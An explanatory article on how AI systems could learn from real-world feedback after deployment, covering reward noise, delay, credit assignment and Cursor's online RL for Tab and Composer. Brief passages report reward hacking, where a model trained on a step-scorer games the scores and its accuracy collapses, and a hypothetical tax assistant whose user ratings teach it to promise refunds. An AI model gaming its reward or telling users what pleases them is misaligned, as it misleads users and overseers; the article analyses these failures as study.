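# Learning from sparse and delayed real-world feedback after deployment

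## How feedback after deployment differs from rewards in training

Most AI systems in commercial use are trained before release, and every customer gets the same fixed model until the next release. *Deployment outcomes* are the things that happen in the world because of a deployed system's actions, such as a company shipping or discarding code the model wrote, or a customer returning or leaving. These outcomes contain information about how good the actions were, and a system that could use this information would improve by doing its job.

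Reinforcement learning is the obvious tool for learning from feedback after deployment. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they went, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards. Developers already use it before release, in practice environments that return the reward within minutes. *Online reinforcement learning* continues the process after release by repeatedly updating the system on rewards for actions that recent versions of it took while in use. Most of the difficulty lies in the quality of the feedback.

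### A coding agent in training

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands to carry out a request such as "let users schedule recurring invoices". In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding agent on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent gets a real software project, frozen at a particular version, and a request for a specific change. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything it has seen so far. Here the rule is a neural network, and improving the policy means changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A *rollout* is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last.

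When the rollout ends, a program runs tests on the result and computes the *reward*, the number that training tries to raise. Some tests check the requested behaviour, and the agent never sees these. Others check that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the share of the requested-behaviour tests that pass, but it falls to zero if any existing behaviour breaks. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks one of a hundred old functions scores 0. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the change passes every specified test and 0 otherwise. Both are *verifiable rewards*, meaning that an automatic check computes them, and Mehta and colleagues call training on such rewards a standard stage in making coding agents.

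A score of 0.25 is hard to interpret by itself because the task may be easy or nearly impossible. So the trainer has the agent attempt the same task eight times and compares the scores. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If all eight attempts score the same, the task contributes nothing to the update.

The comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same place, which requires a *reset*, the return of the environment to an earlier state. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) describes how software creates a sealed environment, runs the agent's commands in it, and then resets or discards it so that one attempt cannot affect another. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells such environments, so they have an interest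 in the subject. They found that an attempt of 150 actions took between 23 and 43 seconds of environment time, excluding the model's own computation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind a widely used code editor, describes environments that its engineers can copy mid-attempt, including files and working memory.

The eight attempts also come from the current model, the same version that training is about to update. Researchers call such data *on-policy*. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same with ten attempts per problem. An update is meant to correct the current model's behavior, and attempts by an older version contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make. To keep its attempts current, Cursor sends the new weights to the machines that generate them after every training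 step, and those machines can switch to the new weights halfway through a rollout.

In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that such practice needs an environment that is resettable, efficient (it allows a great many attempts) and rewardable (some automatic process can score each attempt).

### The same agent at work

Now a company puts the agent to use. A developer asks it to add recurring invoices. The agent writes one change, the tests pass, and a reviewer merges it into the product in autumn. In January, a colleague moves the nightly invoice job from midnight to 2:30 a.m. In March, the invoices never go out on the night American clocks skip from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m., because 2:30 does not occur.

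No test had tried a job set for an hour that the clock change skips. Such a test would have exposed the agent's careless handling of local time before the merge, even though the job still ran at midnight then. The company also sees only the results of the change it merged. The agent might have written seven other versions, some of which would have handled the clock correctly, but nobody will ever observe them in that product over that winter. This is *bandit feedback*, in which one sees only the result of the action taken. The name comes from the slot machine, whose player learns only what the chosen lever paid. A single training rollout has the same limitation, but the trainer can reset the environment and try other actions.

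The related term "contextual bandit" is narrower. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn while interacting with people, uses it only for problems in which a decision doesn't affect the next situation. The coding agent's work doesn't fit that definition, because the change it makes on Thursday is part of the code it edits on Friday.

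Somebody then has to decide what the March failure implies about the autumn change. The agent wrote the weakness into the code, the reviewer missed it, and the colleague's harmless-looking edit in January set it off. This is a problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later outcome and how much each contributed. Training has a mild form of the problem, since one final score covers a whole series of commands. Cursor's method applies the final reward to everything the model wrote along the way and relies on many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones. The company with the missing invoices has only one attempt to learn from, spread over months and mixed with other people's work.

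### Five defects, and a world that moves

Compared with feedback from a test suite, deployment feedback is late, rare, noisy, missing for reasons related to the outcome, and impossible to repeat. These five problems have different effects and need different remedies, although people often call them all "sparse feedback".

*Delayed feedback* arrives after the system has taken many further actions. Gazi and colleagues describe a phone app that encourages exercise, with the real aim of improving the user's heart health after six months. At two messages a day, the app sends about 360 before the outcome is known. It may have repeated the same mistake in most of them, and the developers may since have replaced the version that made it, in which case the feedback is no longer on-policy. Early impressions can also mislead, because a step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm,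 and still contribute to long-term success (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*).

Feedback can be rare even when it arrives quickly. *Sparse feedback* means either a signal on only a small share of actions or one signal for a long series of them. A restaurant that serves two hundred dinners and gets one review has sparse feedback in both senses, because the review also reduces the soup, the waiter and the bill to a single star rating. Verifiable rewards are usually sparse in the second sense, but nearly every rollout gets one.

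Noise means that equally good actions receive different verdicts. A passenger may give a careful taxi driver two stars because the traffic was bad. A team may revert sound code because the company has dropped the product, while bad code survives because nobody opens the page it serves. Vague requests add noise because two competent reviewers can disagree about the same change. In Cursor's collection of real tasks from its own engineers, the median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor compares it with, and real requests often allow several valid solutions. Noise averages out over enough similar cases, though this can take many cases.

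After deployment, feedback can be missing because the system served people badly, which biases the feedback that remains. A hairdresser who asks current customers whether they like their haircuts will hear mostly praise, because the unhappy ones have gone to another salon. Surveying more of the remaining customers only makes the hairdresser surer of a wrong conclusion. Gazi and colleagues describe the same problem in health apps, where badly delivered prompts can lead a person to remove the app, so the record stops where the system did worst. Training also has missing data, but it is mostly harmless. When containers crash, *SWE-Master* keeps those failures from influencing the learning, while Mehta and colleagues discard the affected group of attempts and draw a new one. Both approaches are reasonable as long as crashes have little to do with the quality of the code.

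The fifth defect is that real situations usually cannot be reset. A candidate cannot repeat a job interview under the same conditions to find out whether a different opening answer would have won the job. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the ability to repeat a task many times "grindability" and distinguishes it from verifiability. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but a developer cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. In a software project, each of the thousand agents can work on its own identical copy. Court cases, elections and new businesses are harder still, because the outcome may take months or years and no one can rerun the events with one action changed to see whether it mattered.

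A signal can have one of these defects without having them all. For example, a sale that follows an advertisement is a clear signal, but it may come days later. A thumbs-up comes immediately, but few users give one.

The world also changes, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. This is a problem even for perfect feedback, since a correct lesson about last year's users can be wrong for this year's. Gazi and colleagues follow several versions of HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that promotes walking. It first served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, then people with obesity in the Southwest. Gazi and colleagues contrast HeartSteps with an AI driver that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it as a fixed policy, which worked partly because the game's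 rules and physics stay the same from race to race. Change also makes delayed feedback less useful, because the later it arrives, the more out of date it is likely to be. By March, for example, the team may have rewritten half of the invoicing code.

### What "learning after deployment" can mean

In a footnote to their essay, Silver and Sutton allow a system to adapt "by any means", whether by changing a network's weights or by using feedback held in its context, the text available to the model while it works. This broad wording obscures a difference that matters in practice. At least three arrangements are called learning after deployment.

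The strictest of the three is to update the weights of the model in use. The March fault becomes a low reward, and training shifts the network slightly away from the choices that led to the fault. The agent then behaves differently in every later job that resembles this one, including jobs for other customers if they share the model. Patel's 2026 essay calls this continual learning, and it is the only one that amounts to online reinforcement learning.

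An agent can also write to an external memory. After a fault, it might add the line "do not schedule jobs between two and three in the morning" to a file that it reads before its next task. The network doesn't change, so the lesson is lost if the file is deleted. Notes are easy to write, and people can inspect and correct them, but they preserve only what somebody thought to write down. Patel (2025) saw this when using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which condenses a long session into a summary. The agent would then often undo an optimisation that had taken them a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

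A developer can also collect feedback for the next model release. The company logs merges, reverts and complaints, its engineers clean up the logs, and some months later they train a successor. Gazi and colleagues treat this learning between deployments as a separate stage, in which people can rethink the whole system, including which actions it may take, what it measures and what counts as reward. In clinical trials this is often the only stage at which they may do so, because changing the learning algorithm during a trial can invalidate the results. Delayed feedback does less harm here, since the engineers wait months before training the next model anyway. However, the deployed model repeats its mistakes until the successor replaces it, and the successor learns from logs of an older model's behaviour.

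The difference between collecting data for later training and updating a model in use depends on how often developers train it. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, recalls that developers in the scenario add a round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the job. With daily training, it hardly matters whether the result is called a new release or a model that learns on the job.

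### Why the question came up in 2025

Specialists in reinforcement learning already knew about all of these problems. Two texts brought them to a wider public within a few months of each other.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", published by David Silver and Richard Sutton in April 2025, argues that human-written data is approaching its limit as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and coding. It predicts that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience, in "streams" lasting months or years instead of short, separate conversations. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results, sales or a resting heart rate. A person who reports that a cake tasted good supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe on paper does not, because the expert judges it before seeing the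 result. The paper's main example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. However, a proof checker gives a definite verdict and allows endless new attempts, so AlphaProof faced none of the difficulties that a health assistant or a sales agent would.

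In June 2025, Patel wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying up transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at this work, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve with use. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it by the next. He called this lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" and compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

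The essay drew replies from people who build these systems. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast some months later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in August that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. In a follow-up that year, Patel turned from the problem's effect on users to its effect on developers. He estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI laboratory's computing power goes into serving customers, and that almost none of that work improves the model that does it.

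## How much delay, missing answers and noise slow learning

A company that serves millions of customers collects many outcomes, but each one carries little information about any single action. Statistical methods give rough estimates of how little. Delay alone slows learning fairly little as long as the world stays the same. Rare answers, wrong answers and long series of actions that share one reward slow it much more, and their effects multiply.

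### One reward for a hundred actions

Developers of language models mostly use *policy gradient* methods, which estimate how to shift the network's weights so that the expected reward rises. In the notation of *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, the estimate from one rollout is

$$\hat g = (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $H$ is the number of actions, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. $R$ is the final reward, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score of eight attempts at the same task.

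The factor $R-b$ stands outside the sum, so it multiplies the update for every action. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 100 steps, makes three mistakes, and scores 1 where the average attempt scores 0.5. Training then makes all 100 steps more likely, including the mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applies the same rule to text in GRPO, a widely used method it introduced for comparing attempts within a group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same value, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mistakes become less likely only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the failures.

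If the 100 actions contribute independently and equally to the variation in the result, each accounts for 1% of the variance, and the other 99% is noise when judging that action. The number of rollouts needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the variance, so isolating one action takes roughly 100 times as many rollouts as it would if the action had its own score. The same rollouts can be used to judge all 100 actions, so judging them all takes no more rollouts than judging one. An action that accounts for half of the variance needs only about twice as many rollouts as it would with its own score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the general rule that the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of steps if the terms for different steps are uncorrelated.

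The usual remedy is *discounting*, which shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for every step between it and the action. A factor of 0.99 gives a reach of about 100 steps, according to *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). Discounting reduces noise by neglecting distant effects. This works well in Atari games, where most actions have short-lived consequences, but badly for the exercise app that sends 360 messages before anyone measures the user's heart health. With a factor of 0.99, the first message would get less than 3% of the credit or blame that the last one does.

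### How many answers a comparison needs

Rare feedback is costly even when each outcome follows from a single action. Imagine a company that wants to know whether a new version of its support assistant satisfies 72% of users, compared with 70% for the old one. A standard formula gives the number of answers it needs for each version:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the satisfaction rate and $d$ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With $p = 0.7$ and $d = 0.02$, the company needs 8,400 answers per version. If only 1% of users answer, it needs 840,000 conversations per version. A company with 10,000 conversations a day, split evenly between the versions, would wait 168 days.

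Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, large improvements take far fewer answers to detect. Detecting a jump from 70% to 80% would take about 340 answers per version, while detecting a gain of half a percentage point would take about 134,000. A team can therefore have enough feedback to fix a poor assistant's major faults but too little to make small improvements to a good one.

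Online reinforcement learning doesn't have to establish each difference this firmly before acting on it, because the errors in many small, uncertain steps can average out. But it can't extract more information than the answers contain, so the formula is still a fair guide to how much feedback a small improvement takes.

### When the answers are wrong

Some answers will also be wrong. If a share $e$ of yes-or-no answers flips at random, the visible difference between the two versions shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, and the number of answers needed grows by

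$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

When 30% of answers are flipped, the two-point difference shrinks to 0.8 points, which multiplies the number of answers needed by 6.25. In the support example, the factor is about 7.25 because flipping also moves the satisfaction rate closer to 50%, where answers vary most. The company then needs about 61,000 answers per version, or 6.1 million conversations if 1% of users answer.

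The errors in this example are equally common in both directions, which is the benign case. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow the two kinds of error to differ. A false positive is a bad answer that earns a reward, and a false negative is a good answer that doesn't. They define

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

and derive how the share $q$ of bad answers changes under an idealised version of GRPO:

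$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the spread of the observed rewards $\sigma$ are both positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model improves or gets worse. If $J$ is positive, bad answers disappear, and noise only slows this down. If $J$ is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small language model on Python tasks while corrupting the rewards at random, and accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of $J$. Regardless of noise, a model that never produces a good answer can't improve, because there is nothing to reinforce. In that case, $q$ equals 1 and the right-hand side of the equation is zero.

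Human approval can push $J$ below zero more easily than a test suite, which would have to be very bad to do so. Suppose users of a tax assistant approve of 60% of correct answers, many of which tell them to pay, and 70% of wrong answers that promise a refund. Then $J$ is −0.1, and each new batch of ratings trains the assistant to promise refunds.

Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small sample with known answers and adjusts the rewards. On a set of programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5%, but another's only from 8.55% to 8.68%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that GRPO cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the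 spread. A correction also cannot recover information that the noise destroyed. It assumes that errors are random among good answers and among bad ones, but in the tax example they depend on whether the user likes the news.

### What delay costs

Theorists measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, the total reward it loses by not choosing the best single option from the start. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved limits on how much regret delayed feedback adds.

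In a *stochastic* problem, where each option has a fixed distribution of results, delay adds to the regret without changing the rest of it. For each inferior option, delay adds at most the gap between that option and the best one, multiplied by the largest number of the inferior option's answers outstanding at once. With the 70% and 72% assistants and at most 1,000 outstanding answers, delay reduces the total number of satisfied users by at most 20, whether the system runs for a month or ten years.

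One method keeps a queue of answers for each option. A learner designed for immediate feedback takes its answers from these queues as though there were no delay. When it needs an answer about an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until one arrives. This works if the options never change, because an old answer about an option is then as good as a new one.

In an *adversarial* problem, results can change over time in any way, including the worst possible one, and the effect of delay on regret becomes multiplicative. Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its own answer before choosing again. With 1,000 answers outstanding, there are 1,001 copies, and each learns from about a thousandth of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, as it does for many standard methods, their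 upper limit on regret rises by a factor of about 32. They could not prove that the increase has to be this large for bandit feedback. A later result lowers the factor to about 10 when there are ten options.

That later result appears in Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, whose own subject is harder. Joulani and colleagues assume that every answer comes with a label showing which decision it belongs to. A company that advertises on radio, on television and online sees only its total sales, to which many earlier advertisements contributed over different lengths of time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this anonymous, composite feedback. In the adversarial setting, with $K$ options, $T$ decisions and effects that last at most $d$ further rounds, the best achievable regret is, apart from constants and logarithms:

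| Feedback | Regret | With 10 options and a delay of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $\sqrt{KT}$ | baseline |
| Delayed, with labels | $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$ | about 10 times the baseline |
| Delayed and mixed together | $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ | about 32 times the baseline |

Their algorithm handles the mixing by switching actions less often. It holds each action for at least $2d+1$ rounds and learns only from the last $d+1$, when earlier actions no longer affect the results. It also varies the length of these blocks at random, so that an adversary who controls the results cannot exploit the schedule. If the company's advertisements affect sales for up to 90 days, it must run each campaign for at least 181 days, so it can learn from only about two campaigns a year.

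Mixing rewards from different actions does less harm when the environment is stable. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report a 2018 result by Pike-Burke and others for stochastic problems in which each reward arrives all at once, at an unknown time. If the learner knows the average delay, its regret is of the same order as when each reward is labelled with the action that produced it. Real deployments fall somewhere between the stochastic and adversarial settings. A recommender system's customers aren't trying to make it fail, but their tastes change over the year.

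### Rewards seen only at the end

The results on delay concern separate decisions, but an agent's actions also change the situations it meets later. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study when such an agent can learn efficiently from only one reward at the end of each episode. Their results are encouraging for some problems and very discouraging for others.

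On the encouraging side, they give an algorithm that needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how complicated the reward and value functions are. Halving the permitted error quadruples this number, and doubling the length $H$ of the episodes multiplies it by eight. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard it is for one fixed collection of experience to represent everything that the possible policies might encounter. It is small if all sensible policies lead to similar situations, and large if each leads somewhere different. The number of episodes is only about $H$ times what a comparable algorithm needs when it sees a reward after every step. For 100 steps, that is the same factor of 100 as in the simple example above.

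The algorithm considers many possible explanations of the final rewards, each assigning a reward to every step and a value to every situation. It favours explanations that fit past episodes and predict a high total reward. To test that prediction, it runs one episode for each step $h$, following the policy expected to earn the high total up to step $h$ and a fixed reference policy afterwards. Varying the step at which it switches helps to locate where the reward comes from. Chen and colleagues show that the step rewards and the values have to be estimated together, because a learner that estimates the rewards first can get stuck where it gathers no useful data.

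The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The functions the learner can represent must include nearly correct versions of the rewards and of the value of each action (*realizability*). They must also remain adequate when the learner calculates the value of one step from the value of the next (*completeness*). The calculation is impractical in general, but if each action has a fully predictable effect on the next situation, it becomes much simpler and completeness is unnecessary. A sealed software environment comes close to meeting this condition, but a learner that deals with customers can't fully predict how they will respond.

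Chen and colleagues prove a discouraging result for a family of problems with only two steps, in which the learner even knows how its actions change the situation. The rewards depend on $d$ features. If the learner sees a reward after each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. If it sees only the total, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. Doubling the number of features quadruples the requirement in the first case but roughly squares it in the second, so a thousand episodes become a million. The proof shows that the problem is as hard as a known search problem in which nearly all choices earn the same reward, so the learner finds out almost nothing from a failure about where to look next. Chen and colleagues constructed the family to be difficult, and ordinary tasks may be nothing like it. But the result rules out any general guarantee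 that enough final outcomes will make up for missing intermediate ones.

The theorem compares final rewards with *true* step rewards, which a deployed system seldom has, so it is a weaker argument for rewarding each step than it first appears. Developers can train a second model to score steps, but the policy may then learn to get higher scores without doing the task better. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a mathematics model trained on the scores of a fixed step-scoring model stopped marking its final answers, and its accuracy fell to about 4%. Adding the true final reward didn't prevent the collapse. When the same scorer served only as a baseline for the final reward, training was stable but no better than without the scorer. These results come from a single scorer on mathematics problems, so they may not hold for other tasks.

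### Learning from an older version's actions

If complaints about March conversations arrive in June, after three model updates, those conversations are *off-policy* data, meaning that an older version of the model produced them. The policy gradient formula doesn't apply to them directly, and the usual methods for language models don't store old samples, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

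*Importance weighting* makes old data usable by multiplying each old reward by

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old version of the exercise app sent a reminder on half of all occasions, and the new version sends one on 60%. A result that followed a reminder gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a result that followed no reminder gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On average, the weighted results match what the new version would have achieved.

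The weights multiply over a series of decisions. After 100 decisions, a record's combined weight can be anywhere from almost zero to more than 80 million, so a few unusual records dominate the average. In this example, the average squared weight grows by 4% with each decision. If the decisions are independent, it reaches about 50 after 100 decisions and 1.4 million after 360. The developers would need roughly that many times more old records than fresh ones for the same precision, even though the two versions differ by only ten percentage points. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the error the weights were meant to remove.

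Weighting also has two requirements that ordinary products often fail to meet. The company must know how likely the old version was to take each action, which Gazi and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in this literature. The old version must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If an assistant always gave its top-ranked answer, there is no evidence about the second-ranked one. Even when both requirements are met, weighting corrects only for changes in the policy, so if the users have changed since March, the weighted results still describe the March users.

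*Q-learning* avoids these multiplied weights. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, and can reuse old data many times. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an essay by a researcher in the field, mentions a robot dog that learned to walk in 20 minutes with such methods. But each estimate depends on an estimate for the next step, so errors build up along the chain of estimates. The researcher doubts that current versions work beyond about 100 meaningful decisions. He and his colleagues tested standard methods on long simulated robot tasks and puzzles, with datasets of up to a billion records, about a thousand times the usual size. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and only techniques that shortened the chain helped consistently.

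### Which assumptions deployments break

The most fragile assumption in the results on delay is that how long an answer takes doesn't depend on what the answer is. For example, unhappy customers with a yearly subscription might cancel in the first month, while happy ones renew after twelve. A version released last month will then have produced only cancellations, and will look worse than the old version only because it is newer. Advertising systems face the same problem with late sales and model the delay explicitly.

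The sample-size formula assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose version A satisfies 70% of its users, and 1% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Measured satisfaction is then 54%. Version B satisfies only 68%, but its complaint button is harder to find, so just 1.5% of the dissatisfied users respond. Its measured satisfaction is 59%. The company would pick the worse version, and it would need far fewer than 8,400 answers to do so, because the measured difference is larger than the true one.

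The formula also treats answers as independent, but ten bad ratings from one irritated customer give less information than ratings from ten customers. Learning during deployment can create further dependence, as Gazi and colleagues explain. If an app uses Anna's response to decide what to send Ben, their records are no longer independent, and standard calculations of uncertainty can be wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can play episode after episode under the same rules, but most real situations cannot be reset. A comparison that takes 168 days also relies on the product, its users and its competitors staying much the same for nearly half a year.

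These problems are worst where there is little interaction, as in health and education. Gazi and colleagues point out that an algorithm with good long-run guarantees can still do very badly at first, and a patient in a six-month programme may finish before it improves. Developers also can't check the guarantee in practice, because they would need to know how well the best policy would have done. Worst-case bounds on regret can also be too pessimistic for the specific problem.

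Most of the remedies that Gazi and colleagues survey reduce noise but introduce some systematic error. Developers can use a simpler model, combine data from many people, or choose a nearer-term goal. They can also replace the late outcome with a *proxy outcome*, an early signal that tends to move with it, such as whether the user went for a walk today. The exercise app then gets feedback every day instead of once after six months. But the proxy is useful only while it tracks the real outcome, and people who are nagged into walking today may stop using the app within a few months.

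## A code editor that retrains on accepted and rejected edits

Cursor trains two of the models in its code editor on users' reactions. Tab suggests code as a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion within seconds. Composer is a coding agent that handles whole requests, and its users usually respond within an hour. Both models get fast and plentiful feedback, so if online reinforcement learning works anywhere after deployment, it should work for them. Most public information about the results comes from Cursor's own engineers.

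### Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the developer's next edit, and if it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Bad suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and better predictions can't prevent all of them. Someone who has just opened an empty file might write almost anything next, so suggesting nothing is often best. Jain describes how GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this in 2022. A small separate model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot skipped any that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted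 Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject, so they trained it with a policy gradient method.

In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$, the chance that the developer accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes suggestions only above that threshold. At exactly 25%, the developer rejects three suggestions for every one accepted, and the penalties cancel the reward. To set any other threshold $c$, the reward is $1-c$ for an acceptance and $-c$ for a rejection. The threshold can't be learned from the data, because somebody has to decide how many interruptions a useful suggestion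 is worth.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and make more suggestions there. In the simplified version, at least, a suggestion that the developer accepts and then deletes a minute later still earns the full 0.75.

Developers accept or reject each suggestion separately, so Tab mostly avoids the credit assignment problem of long agent runs. Jain's formula assumes that Tab doesn't influence the code it will see next. Every accepted suggestion does change the code, but the assumption is a reasonable approximation for such small decisions. A more practical problem is that Cursor never learns whether a developer would have accepted a suggestion that Tab hid, so the model has to keep showing some suggestions it would otherwise hide.

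After an update, the records from the old model are off-policy, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh data. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, in which Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgments and release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and developers accepted 25. The new model would show 79, and developers would still accept about 25 but reject 54 instead of 75, so they would get about as much help with fewer interruptions.

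If Cursor had hidden 21% of the old suggestions, and users would have accepted none of them, the accept rate would have risen by 27%, nearly as much as it actually did. The two published percentages therefore don't show whether the training taught Tab to recognise suggestions that almost nobody wanted, or whether Tab lost some good suggestions and made up for them with better predictions elsewhere. Jain gives no margins of error and no comparison with a separate filter like Copilot's.

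An attempt to reproduce the method shows how much it depends on having many users. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the makers of the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, describes an open-source editor plugin modified to report an acceptance if the user pressed Tab, and a rejection if the user made some other edit or let ten seconds pass. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so they had a large language model score each completion from 0 to 10 instead. Their small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, overtaking a model about 20 times its size. The experiment shows that outsiders can rebuild the training system, but not whether acceptances from real users would have improved the model as much.

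### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is harder to train on users' reactions because it may read files, run commands and edit code in several places before the user responds. Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained that engineers can imitate a developer's computer closely, but that the developer, who directs the agent and judges its work, is much harder to imitate. Another model can simulate the developer, but its errors then become part of the training. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' reactions, a method it calls real-time RL.

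Each cycle begins with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, that is already serving users. The editor records how users respond to the model's output. Cursor's data systems collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all of the model's weights. The new version may be worse in some unexpected way, so Cursor tests it, including on its own collection of real engineering tasks. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The process takes about five hours, so several new versions can reach users in one day.

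This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress.

One reason for the noise is that each request produces only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs the model during Cursor's training, made this point on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, the trainer can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. For example, half of all requests might be easy and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 10% of the time. If the trainer compares each attempt with the average for the same task, the variance is 0.09. If it can only compare each attempt with the overall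 average of 50%, the variance is 0.25, so it needs nearly three times as many attempts for the same precision. Users' inconsistent reactions add more noise.

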